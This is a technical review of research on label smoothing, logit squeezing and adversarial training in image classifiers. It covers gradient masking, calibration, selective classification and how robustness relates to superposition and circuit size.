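The standard defence is adversarial training, which creates attacked versions of the training pictures at every step and trains the network to classify them correctly. This can take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) looked for ways to improve on it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, and later papers credit them with a faster alternative called logit squeezing. It adds β times the overall size of the logits to the loss, much like the logit penalty but without the square.

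In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues proposed that either method could replace adversarial training if random Gaussian noise was also added to the training images. They tested this mainly with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack with full access to the network's parameters. It calculates how each pixel affects the loss, changes every pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats this while keeping the total change to each pixel within a limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 8 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255.

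The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 steps of PGD. One version of the attack is designed to raise the cross-entropy loss, and the other to close the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect logit.

| Training | Original pictures | Attack on the loss | Attack on the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.95, with noise | 90.7% | 53.9% | 40.7% |
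| Logit squeezing, β = 10, with noise | 92.7% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

An attacker can choose the more effective attack, so the lower figure in each row matters more. By this measure, logit squeezing beat adversarial training by 3 points, but label smoothing did worse than adversarial training at every setting reported for CIFAR-10. The smoothing was also extreme, since with ten classes α = 0.95 sets a target confidence of 0.145, barely above the 0.1 of a uniform guess.

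On MNIST, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 30 per cent of the brightness range, label smoothing reached at best 83.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.2 per cent for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, logit squeezing reached 26.0 per cent accuracy after 200 attack steps, compared with 16.5 per cent for adversarial training, but the adversarial training had used only a weak two-step attack.

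### The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap

Shafahi and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for the smallest change that turns the correct class y into another class k. If the logits were linear in the pixels, each pixel would have to change by about

ε = (z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zₖ‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator is the gradient gap, which sums how strongly each pixel affects the difference between the two logits.

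Suppose the logit gap is 10 and the gradient gap is 2 per brightness level. A change of 5 levels then closes the logit gap, so an attack with a limit of 8 levels succeeds. Dividing all the logits by 10 makes the network much less confident, but it also reduces the gradient gap to 0.2, so the attack still needs only 5 levels. Lower confidence helps only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap. If the gradient gap fell to 0.05 while the logit gap fell to 1, the attack would need 20 levels and would fail.

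*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) gives a similar condition that contains only the gradient gap, and concludes that smoothing makes networks more robust "at least against gradient-based attack methods". Smoothing also shrinks the logit gap, so leaving that gap out makes smoothing look better than it is.

The measurements by Shafahi and colleagues support the complete formula. Adversarial training reduced both the logit gap and the gradient gap, but it reduced the gradient gap much more. Label smoothing without noise made the MNIST network slightly less robust, because it reduced the logit gap at least as much as the gradient gap. Under 40 steps of PGD, accuracy was zero with smoothing alone at α = 0.2, 11 to 12 per cent with noise alone and 77 per cent with both.

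A finite target favours even margins, which may explain this combined effect, though the paper does not give this explanation. Noise makes the logit gap vary between noisy copies of the same picture, especially where the logits depend strongly on the pixels. Smoothed labels penalise that variation, so the network can lower its loss by reducing the gradient gap.

However, a network can give steady answers on pictures with random noise and still be easy to attack. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the effects of random changes to them mostly cancel out. In the linear approximation, an attack that changes every value by 8 in the harmful direction can move the logit gap up to 22 times as far as typical noise with a standard deviation of 20.

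### How an attack can fail on a vulnerable network

A successful attack shows that a picture is vulnerable, but a failed one proves little, because a stronger attack might succeed. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) points out that accuracy under any attack is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the best one. PGD follows the gradient, so a training method can make it fail by making the gradient misleading, without moving the decision boundary further from the pictures. This is called gradient masking.

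*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a single input x that starts at 0 and can move 2 units either way. Moving right lowers the correct logit, and moving left raises the wrong one. At the start, the correct logit changes faster, so the attack moves x to the right. It stops at +2, where the correct logit is still larger. Moving left to −2 would have crossed the decision boundary, because the wrong logit is larger there.

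Label smoothing can produce this kind of imbalance because it pushes all the wrong classes towards the same probability, so their logits change little around each picture. Ma and colleagues therefore designed an attack that first targets one of the two logits at a time and then the gap between them.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, found clear signs of gradient masking in a CIFAR-10 network trained with α = 0.9 and no noise. Its accuracy was 64.0 per cent under 10 steps of PGD and 74.8 per cent under 20 steps of half the size. The second attack searches more carefully, so it should succeed at least as often as the first, unless larger steps happen to carry the attack out of regions where the gradient is misleading.

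Adversarial images made by attacking an ordinary network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2 per cent. This attack, which did not use the smoothed network's gradient, was therefore far more effective than one that did. Adversarially trained networks kept about 85 per cent accuracy or more on images transferred in the same way.

### What survives stronger attacks

The stronger attacks in the next table use more steps, larger steps, better starting points or many random restarts. The limits use a scale from 0 to 255.

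| Source | Training | Data and limit | Standard PGD | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Logit squeezing with noise | CIFAR-10, 8 | 49.7% | 40.9% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Logit squeezing with noise | MNIST, 76.5 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Adversarial training | MNIST, 76.5 | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Logit squeezing with noise | CIFAR-10, 16 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
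| Mosbach and colleagues | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 16 | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | Label smoothing, α = 0.9 | CIFAR-10, 8 | 74.8% | 0.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 8 | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Adversarial training with label smoothing, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 8 | 51.2% | 44.5% |

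Label smoothing and logit squeezing lost almost all of their gains in the independent tests, while adversarial training lost little except in the CIFAR-10 experiment with the larger limit. Adding label smoothing to adversarial training seemed to gain 6 points under standard PGD, but the whole gain disappeared under the stronger attack.

The checks by Shafahi and colleagues were too weak to rule out masking, so their result may not be the exception it appears to be. They increased the number of attack steps to 1,000 and, separately, restarted the attack nine times, which lowered accuracy only to 49.9 per cent. They also plotted the loss around eight pictures in random directions and found smooth surfaces. Mosbach and colleagues had to search for the best step size and then restart the attack 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10, and they found bumpy surfaces around pictures in their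 own networks.

None of the independent tests used the 2019 networks, and none combined label smoothing with noise. Some of the robustness reported in 2019 may therefore be real, but the 40.9 per cent for logit squeezing is only an upper limit. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that this is below the 45.8 per cent for adversarial training, though they attacked the adversarially trained network with only 20 steps.

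An attack without gradients is not always the strongest test either. Mosbach and colleagues also used SPSA, which estimates the slope from the network's outputs, and the squeezed MNIST network still scored 54.1 per cent. Restarting the gradient-based attack lowered its accuracy to 5.0 per cent.

Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes them as two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that this variety makes masked gradients unlikely to inflate the results.

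Ma and colleagues report that three defences that add label smoothing to forms of adversarial training were 16 to 28 points better than plain adversarial training under standard PGD, but about 8 points worse under AutoAttack. The figures of 50 to 75 per cent from 2019 and 2020 are therefore of historical interest, and the gains under attack reported in *Gradient Starvation* should also be treated with caution.

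A little smoothing may still help when combined with another defence. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites evidence that moderate smoothing improves adversarial training and excessive smoothing weakens it, and also shows how smoothing can mask gradients in adversarial training. *DeepTrust* (2025) found that smoothing levels of 0.1 and 0.2 improved an Android malware detector's performance under attack, whereas high levels reduced it. But that method mixes the true label with another classifier's predictions instead of the uniform distribution, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary label smoothing.

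### More smoothing for easily attacked pictures

Vulnerability to attack can also guide the choice of smoothing level. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured the smallest change that made a network misclassify each picture. The network was generally more over-confident on pictures that needed only a small change, except on the most vulnerable ImageNet pictures.

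Their method sorts the training pictures by this measure into ten equal groups and gives each group its own smoothing level. All groups start with hard labels. After every pass through the data, the method compares the network's confidence and accuracy on a matching group of validation pictures and updates the target confidence:

new target = old target − rate × (confidence − accuracy)

If confidence is 95 per cent, accuracy is 85 per cent and the rate is 0.05, the target falls by 0.005. The target rises again if the network becomes under-confident. The groups cannot be based on confidence, because a trained network is close to 100 per cent confident on nearly all its training pictures. This is another problem for Soft Label Encoding.

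The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.5 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing, one level found by search | 1.1 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Label smoothing, one level adjusted in training | 1.2 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
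| Ten levels, according to vulnerability | 0.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Adjusting a single confidence level during training was hardly better than searching for a fixed one, so most of the improvement came from giving the groups different levels. If a network is right on 99 per cent of one half of the pictures and 85 per cent of the other, a single level of 92 per cent matches its overall accuracy but is 7 points too low for the first half and 7 points too high for the second.

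The new method's advantage over simpler ones was not always large. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, choosing a softmax temperature after training gave a calibration error of 14.0 points. The new method gave 14.2 when it measured vulnerability once in advance, and 13.2 when it repeated the measurement throughout training, which is much slower. The network's confidence became a better guide to when it might be wrong, but its accuracy stayed almost the same with every method, at about 79 per cent on the original pictures and 52 per cent on the corrupted ones.

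Qin and colleagues did not test whether their method makes a network harder to attack or less reliant on a shortcut. It could make the network rely more on the shortcut and less on the core feature. A network that relies on the background may classify a landbird on water correctly by only a narrow margin, so that a small change to the picture would change its answer. The method would then give this picture one of the softest labels. That may improve calibration, but in the earlier two-class calculation, lowering the target only for exceptions to the shortcut made the shortcut stronger.

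## What lower confidence does to the interpretability of representations

A method can bring a network's confidence closer to its accuracy and still make it harder to see how the network reaches its answers. Researchers call this second property interpretability, but they use the word for at least four different things:

- class clusters, where pictures of the same class lie close together in a hidden layer and far from other classes
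- readable information, where a linear probe can recover a property of the picture, such as an animal's breed, from a layer's activations
- attribution maps, where a heat map of the pixels that most affected the answer marks the relevant object
- single-concept units, where each neuron, or each direction in the space of activations, stands for one concept

A representation can gain on one of these and lose on another. If a network mapped every picture of a dog to the same point, those pictures would form a perfect cluster, but no probe could recover the breed. Or suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b, where a measures fur and b measures grass. A probe can recover a and b exactly, since they are half the sum and half the difference of the activations, but neither neuron represents a single concept. Attribution maps can also fail to show which feature a network uses.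 In Colored MNIST, the colour is on the same pixels as the digit, so a network that used only colour could still produce a map that marks the digit.

### Tighter clusters and lost similarities

The geometry of the last layer explains why label smoothing tightens clusters. Let x be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let wₖ be the weights that turn them into the logit of class k, so that zₖ = x·wₖ. Müller and colleagues call wₖ the template of the class and note that

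‖x − wₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2zₖ + ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the templates usually have about the same length, so a higher logit means a shorter distance to the template. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target gap between the correct logit and each wrong one is 4.51, so a picture's squared distance to each wrong template should be 9.02 greater than its squared distance to the correct one. Hard labels don't require the wrong templates to be equally far away, so a picture of a car can lie much closer to the truck template than to the frog template.

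To see this in trained networks, Müller and colleagues projected the activations onto the plane through the templates of three classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, training with hard labels produced broad clusters, while label smoothing at α = 0.1 produced tight clusters arranged in a regular triangle. The clusters tightened without a gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it was 86.8 per cent without smoothing and 86.7 per cent with it, or on ImageNet, where it was 80.9 per cent in both cases.

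With hard labels, the ImageNet plots showed pictures of toy poodles and miniature poodles spread continuously towards the tench, a fish, so one could measure how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. Label smoothing tightened the clusters and placed the poodles along an arc at equal distance from the tench template, which virtually erased that information. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) reports the same tightening and loss of information for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

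Distillation gives a rough measure of the loss, because a student network learns these similarities from its teacher. On MNIST, Müller and colleagues trained one teacher with dropout and another with label smoothing. The smoothed teacher made fewer errors (0.59 per cent against 0.67), but its student made more (0.91 per cent against 0.74). Because only one teacher had dropout, smoothing may not explain the whole difference. On CIFAR-10, where the teachers differed only in α, the teachers' accuracy rose with α up to 0.6, yet the students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. Students of a hard-label teacher were more accurate than both groups.

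Losing similarity between classes can help for some purposes. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) points out that when smoothing tightens clusters, it also moves similar classes further apart, which makes their features easier to distinguish. Smoothing may therefore help someone tell two breeds of poodle apart, even though it makes it harder to see what a given poodle has in common with other animals.

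The tight clusters also appear mainly in the training data. On CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues found that one very tight cluster of training images spread towards the centre of the plot when they used validation images.

### Compressed features and misplaced attribution

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, trace the compression to the way label smoothing treats mistakes. If one subtracts the hard-label loss from the smoothed loss, the normalising terms of the softmax cancel and leave

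α(z_correct − z̄) = (α/K) Σₖ (z_correct − zₖ)

where z̄ is the average of the K logits. When the network's answer is right, every difference in the sum is positive or zero, and training shrinks the lead of the correct logit. When the answer is wrong, at least one logit exceeds the correct one, its difference is negative, and training can lower this part of the loss by raising that logit further. Zhou and colleagues call the negative terms "error amplification".

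The effect is weaker than the name suggests, because the hard-label part of the loss still corrects the mistake. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 and a wrong class 0.7. With hard labels, the gradients raise the correct logit and lower the wrong one, and their magnitudes add up to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. With smoothing at α = 0.1, the total is 1.4, so the network corrects its mistake about 7 per cent more slowly.

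Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit instead of the correct one:

α(z_max − z̄)

In the same example, this raises the combined strength to 1.6. When the network is right, the two penalties are identical, so both methods have the same target confidence. Comparing them therefore helps separate the effect of limiting confidence from the effect of how mistakes are handled. The next table gives their results for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Spread is the average distance between validation images of the same class, and separation is an index of how distinct the classes are. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe.

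| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Spread within classes | Separation of classes | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 76.4% | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 76.9% | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% |
| Logit penalty | 76.7% | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% |
| MaxSup | 77.7% | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% |

Label smoothing cut the spread by 23 per cent and lowered the probe's accuracy by almost 7 points. MaxSup, with the same target confidence, lowered the accuracy by only 0.4 points. Limiting confidence therefore does not have to destroy the information that a probe can read, although two common methods of limiting it did.

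Zhou and colleagues attribute the probe results to the spread, and say MaxSup keeps more of it than any other method they tried. This is true on the training images, but on the validation images the logit penalty kept more and still had the worst probe accuracy. Class separation doesn't explain the probe results either, since MaxSup separated the classes better than label smoothing and also transferred better. Measuring clusters is evidently a poor substitute for training a probe.

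There is also little evidence that the error term affects accuracy. DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, reached 75.91 per cent on ImageNet with label smoothing and 75.98 per cent with a version without the error term. This 0.07-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the smoothed network, which was 0.16 points in a separate comparison.

Zhou and colleagues used Grad-CAM to attribute predictions to parts of the image. It turns the gradient of a class's score into a heat map. In their examples, the label-smoothed transformer's maps often highlighted unrelated objects, such as a pole near a bird or tubes near a goldfish, and missed parts of the animal, such as a shark's fins. The MaxSup maps covered the animal better, and Zhou and colleagues report that precision and recall for the target region support this.

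Poles and tubes look like shortcuts, but a heat map cannot show whether the network's prediction would change without them. In the prostate experiment by Pohjonen and colleagues, the logit penalty improved accuracy when the shortcut was reversed but did not significantly change the attribution maps. MaxSup also limits confidence, so its better maps are not evidence against low confidence itself.

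### Confidence as a guide to errors

Most users of a classifier see only its answers and confidence, not its hidden layers, and want to use the confidence to decide which answers to check. Calibration does not guarantee that they can. A network that is right on 90 per cent of pictures and reports 90 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users find the mistakes. For users to find them, confidence should be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

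Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing damages this order even where it improves accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes, varying only α. When at most 1 per cent of the accepted answers on ImageNet could be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost no answers. In one street scene, a hard-label network and a smoothed one both mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed network was extremely confident about it.

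They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not seen in training. The table shows ResNet-50's error rate among the 10 per cent of answers in which it was most confident. The last column is calculated from the error counts.

| Training | Photographs | Sketches | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
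| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

Smoothing also let more sketches into the accepted group, 2,362 at α = 0.3 compared with 1,148 under hard labels.

The explanation uses the same gradient as the MaxSup analysis. Compared with hard labels, smoothing pushes the largest logit down by α(1 − 1/K) when the answer is right and up by α/K when it is wrong. If the network is wrong with probability e on a certain kind of picture, the average downward push is

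α(1 − e) − α/K

Xia and colleagues derive this formula. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the downward push on the logit is 0.095 for pictures with an error rate of 5 per cent and 0.040 for those with an error rate of 60 per cent. Smoothing therefore lowers the logit of the more reliable answer more when two answers have equal confidence.

This problem arises where the network fits the smoothed targets badly, which is consistent with the much larger effect on sketches. A network that fitted them perfectly would not have the problem, because mixing every label distribution with the same uniform one doesn't change the order of the top probabilities.

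Xia and colleagues found that the smoothed networks' logits held useful information about their errors that did not show in the softmax probabilities. At the same softmax confidence, wrong answers tended to have a larger top logit than right ones. Dividing the top logit by the length of the logit vector recovers this information. For example, the logits (4, 1, 1) and (6, 3, 3) give identical probabilities, but dividing the top logit by the vector's length gives 0.94 and 0.82, so the second answer counts as less certain. This correction needs no retraining. It greatly improved the ranking for smoothed networks and had little effect on hard-label ones.

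The finding matters for methods that use one network's confidence to decide which training examples contain a shortcut. If that network were trained with smoothed labels, its raw confidence would probably be less useful for identifying its mistakes.

### The claimed trade-off with robustness

Some of the experiments with the logit penalty suggest that whatever makes a network robust to a changed shortcut may also make it harder to understand. If a network recognises cows only by a green background, an analyst who finds that feature can describe the whole decision. This is harder when the network combines horns, legs and outline, because the effect of each feature may depend on the others. If each feature is either present or absent, a rule with one feature has two cases to describe, while a rule in which ten features interact freely has 1,024.

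This argument is about the number of features a network uses, which lower confidence can increase or decrease. The logit penalty seems to have made networks use neglected features on CelebA and Waterbirds. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, label smoothing had the opposite effect on data with a perfect shortcut, and the linear classifier relied on a single altered value in each picture. Such a classifier is very easy to interpret because one weight stands out from the rest, but it is useless once the shortcut is gone. So even if the trade-off is real, lowering the target confidence does not by itself ensure robustness or interpretability.

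None of the studies discussed here trains networks at several target confidences and measures both their reliance on a known shortcut and the interpretability of their representations. The prostate experiment is one of the two closest, but it compared only two training methods and used only attribution maps to examine what the networks had learned. The other, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), compares networks trained on ImageNet with different losses, including label smoothing. The choice of loss changed the accuracy of linear probes on other datasets much more than it changed accuracy on out-of-distribution images. If networks had to lose readable information to become robust, one would expect the two accuracies to change together more closely. But the out-of-distribution tests did not isolate a known shortcut, so the result only weakly suggests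 that robustness does not require this loss of information.

The usual argument against a trade-off between robustness and interpretability is that adversarial training improves both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites earlier evidence that neurons in adversarially trained networks correspond more often to concepts people recognise. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) adds that the representations of these networks transfer better and align more closely with human perception.

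Adversarial robustness is different from robustness to shortcuts, though. Moayeri and colleagues found that many adversarially trained networks relied more on the image background than ordinary networks did. If these networks are also easier to interpret, they would fit the trade-off argument quite well, because they would have become both more interpretable and more dependent on a shortcut. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies measured both properties in the same networks.

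### Superposition in toy models

Networks that resist adversarial attacks are easier to interpret, possibly because they have less superposition. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap, single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and activating one feature slightly activates others. The studies that test this idea vary adversarial training, not target confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about label smoothing or a logit penalty.

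An attacker can exploit these overlaps. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and that the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Changing the target alone shifts its reading by 0.1. Changing the other 50 as well adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total shift is 0.6, six times as large. In normal use, few of these features are active at once, and a small bias can suppress the interference.

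Gorton and Lewis tested the connection in a model with 100 input features and 20 hidden units:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, W is a matrix of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model must reconstruct all 100 features from the 20 hidden values, and it learns to overlap more of them when each is rarely active. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition by ‖W‖²/20, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. This approximates the number of learned features per hidden unit, because the model represents each learned feature with a direction of length about 1.

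They tested how superposition affects robustness, and then how robustness affects superposition. Making features rarer increased superposition and made the models more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dropped when the models arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained new models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs to make them robust. At the same rarity of features, these models had less superposition than ordinary ones and about half the average interference between features. They were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps between features seems to matter as well as their number.

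Real networks allow only a weaker test, because nobody knows their true features in advance. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet-18 trained against attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. At a given sparsity, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. The result could also mean that the activations of more robust networks vary in fewer directions, which should make them easier to rebuild whether or not their features overlap.

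*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training removes superposition by making the model drop features that are easy to attack. In the same toy model, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong, and the values of 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

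The design nearly guarantees this result. The attack could be 10 per cent as large as an average input, and the strong features account for nearly all of an input's size. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the attack is about five times as large as an active weak feature at the highest sparsity. The weak features also contribute little to the loss, since an error proportional to a feature's size adds 900 times as much to the loss for a strong feature as for a weak one.

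A strong feature is also not necessarily a reliable one. The toy model has no labels, so it contains neither shortcuts nor core features, but a bright background would count as a strong feature and a faint outline as a weak one. Adversarial training could therefore leave a clean representation of the background. By similar reasoning, label smoothing might reduce superposition in the last layer, because it discourages the network from representing differences within a class. It might not reduce superposition in earlier layers, and none of these studies measured superposition at different levels of smoothing.

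### More or fewer features, depending on capacity

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They needed a measure that works without knowing the true features, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each direction i in its dictionary. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy:

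F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give only 2.6, because one direction dominates. Superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 means that features must overlap. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken directly from the weights. The absolute counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, so only comparisons under the same settings are meaningful.

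They then trained networks at four attack strengths, from no attack to a change of 0.3 per pixel, on tasks with two to ten classes. Adversarial training up to doubled the number of effective features with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 per cent with ten classes, especially in the early layers.

Whether a network gained or lost features also depended on its capacity. On MNIST, networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features at every number of classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many, but this effect was weaker in narrower versions of the network. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those without it have to drop some features.

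These results contradict the claim that robustness always means fewer features. They are weaker evidence against the claim that superposition causes vulnerability, because a wide layer can gain effective features and still have fewer features than neurons. The effect of limiting confidence might also depend on capacity, so a result from a small network trained with label smoothing could reverse in a large one.

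### Simple representations and small circuits

Counting features does not show how the network combines them. Comparing how easily people can interpret these combinations is fair only if the networks do the same task equally well, since a strong behaviour is easier to find than a weak one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by seven methods to show planted habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often each habit appeared. Even with frequency matched, the success of four interpretability tools varied widely with the training method. They did not vary target confidence, but their result shows why a study that does should match the networks' reliance on the shortcut before comparing how easily people can detect it.

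*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) made such a matched comparison with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Starting from the same model, Elimadi continued training on a billion words and word fragments, once normally and once with attacks on the internal codes for the words. Both versions chose the right name more than 99 per cent of the time when completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

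The adversarially trained model had a simpler representation than the ordinary model by two measures. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65 per cent less error, and fewer of the autoencoder's features were active at the relevant words (1,196, compared with 1,612).

One might expect a simpler representation to have a smaller circuit, the set of internal connections that carries out the task. To measure the circuit's size, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by importance, kept only the top ones intact, and gave the rest the values they would have had with the two names swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original preference for the right name that remains after this replacement.

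| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with the simpler representation needed more connections than the ordinary model to reach 70 per cent faithfulness, but far fewer to reach 95 per cent (about 6 per cent of the total, compared with about half). Elimadi tested only a coarse series of sizes, so the ties may hide real differences, but the gaps at 90 and 95 per cent are too large for this to explain. The gaps also appeared in all four adversarially trained models that passed the checks for accuracy and gradient masking, and in a pair trained on different text.

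The robust model therefore has a large advantage for an analyst who needs a nearly complete account of the behaviour, but none for one who needs only a rough account. This is evidence against a general trade-off between adversarial robustness and interpretability, though it comes from one model and one matched task. On a second task, comparing years, adversarial training lowered the model's score from 0.67 to 0.44, so the circuit there may be smaller simply because the model performs the behaviour less well.
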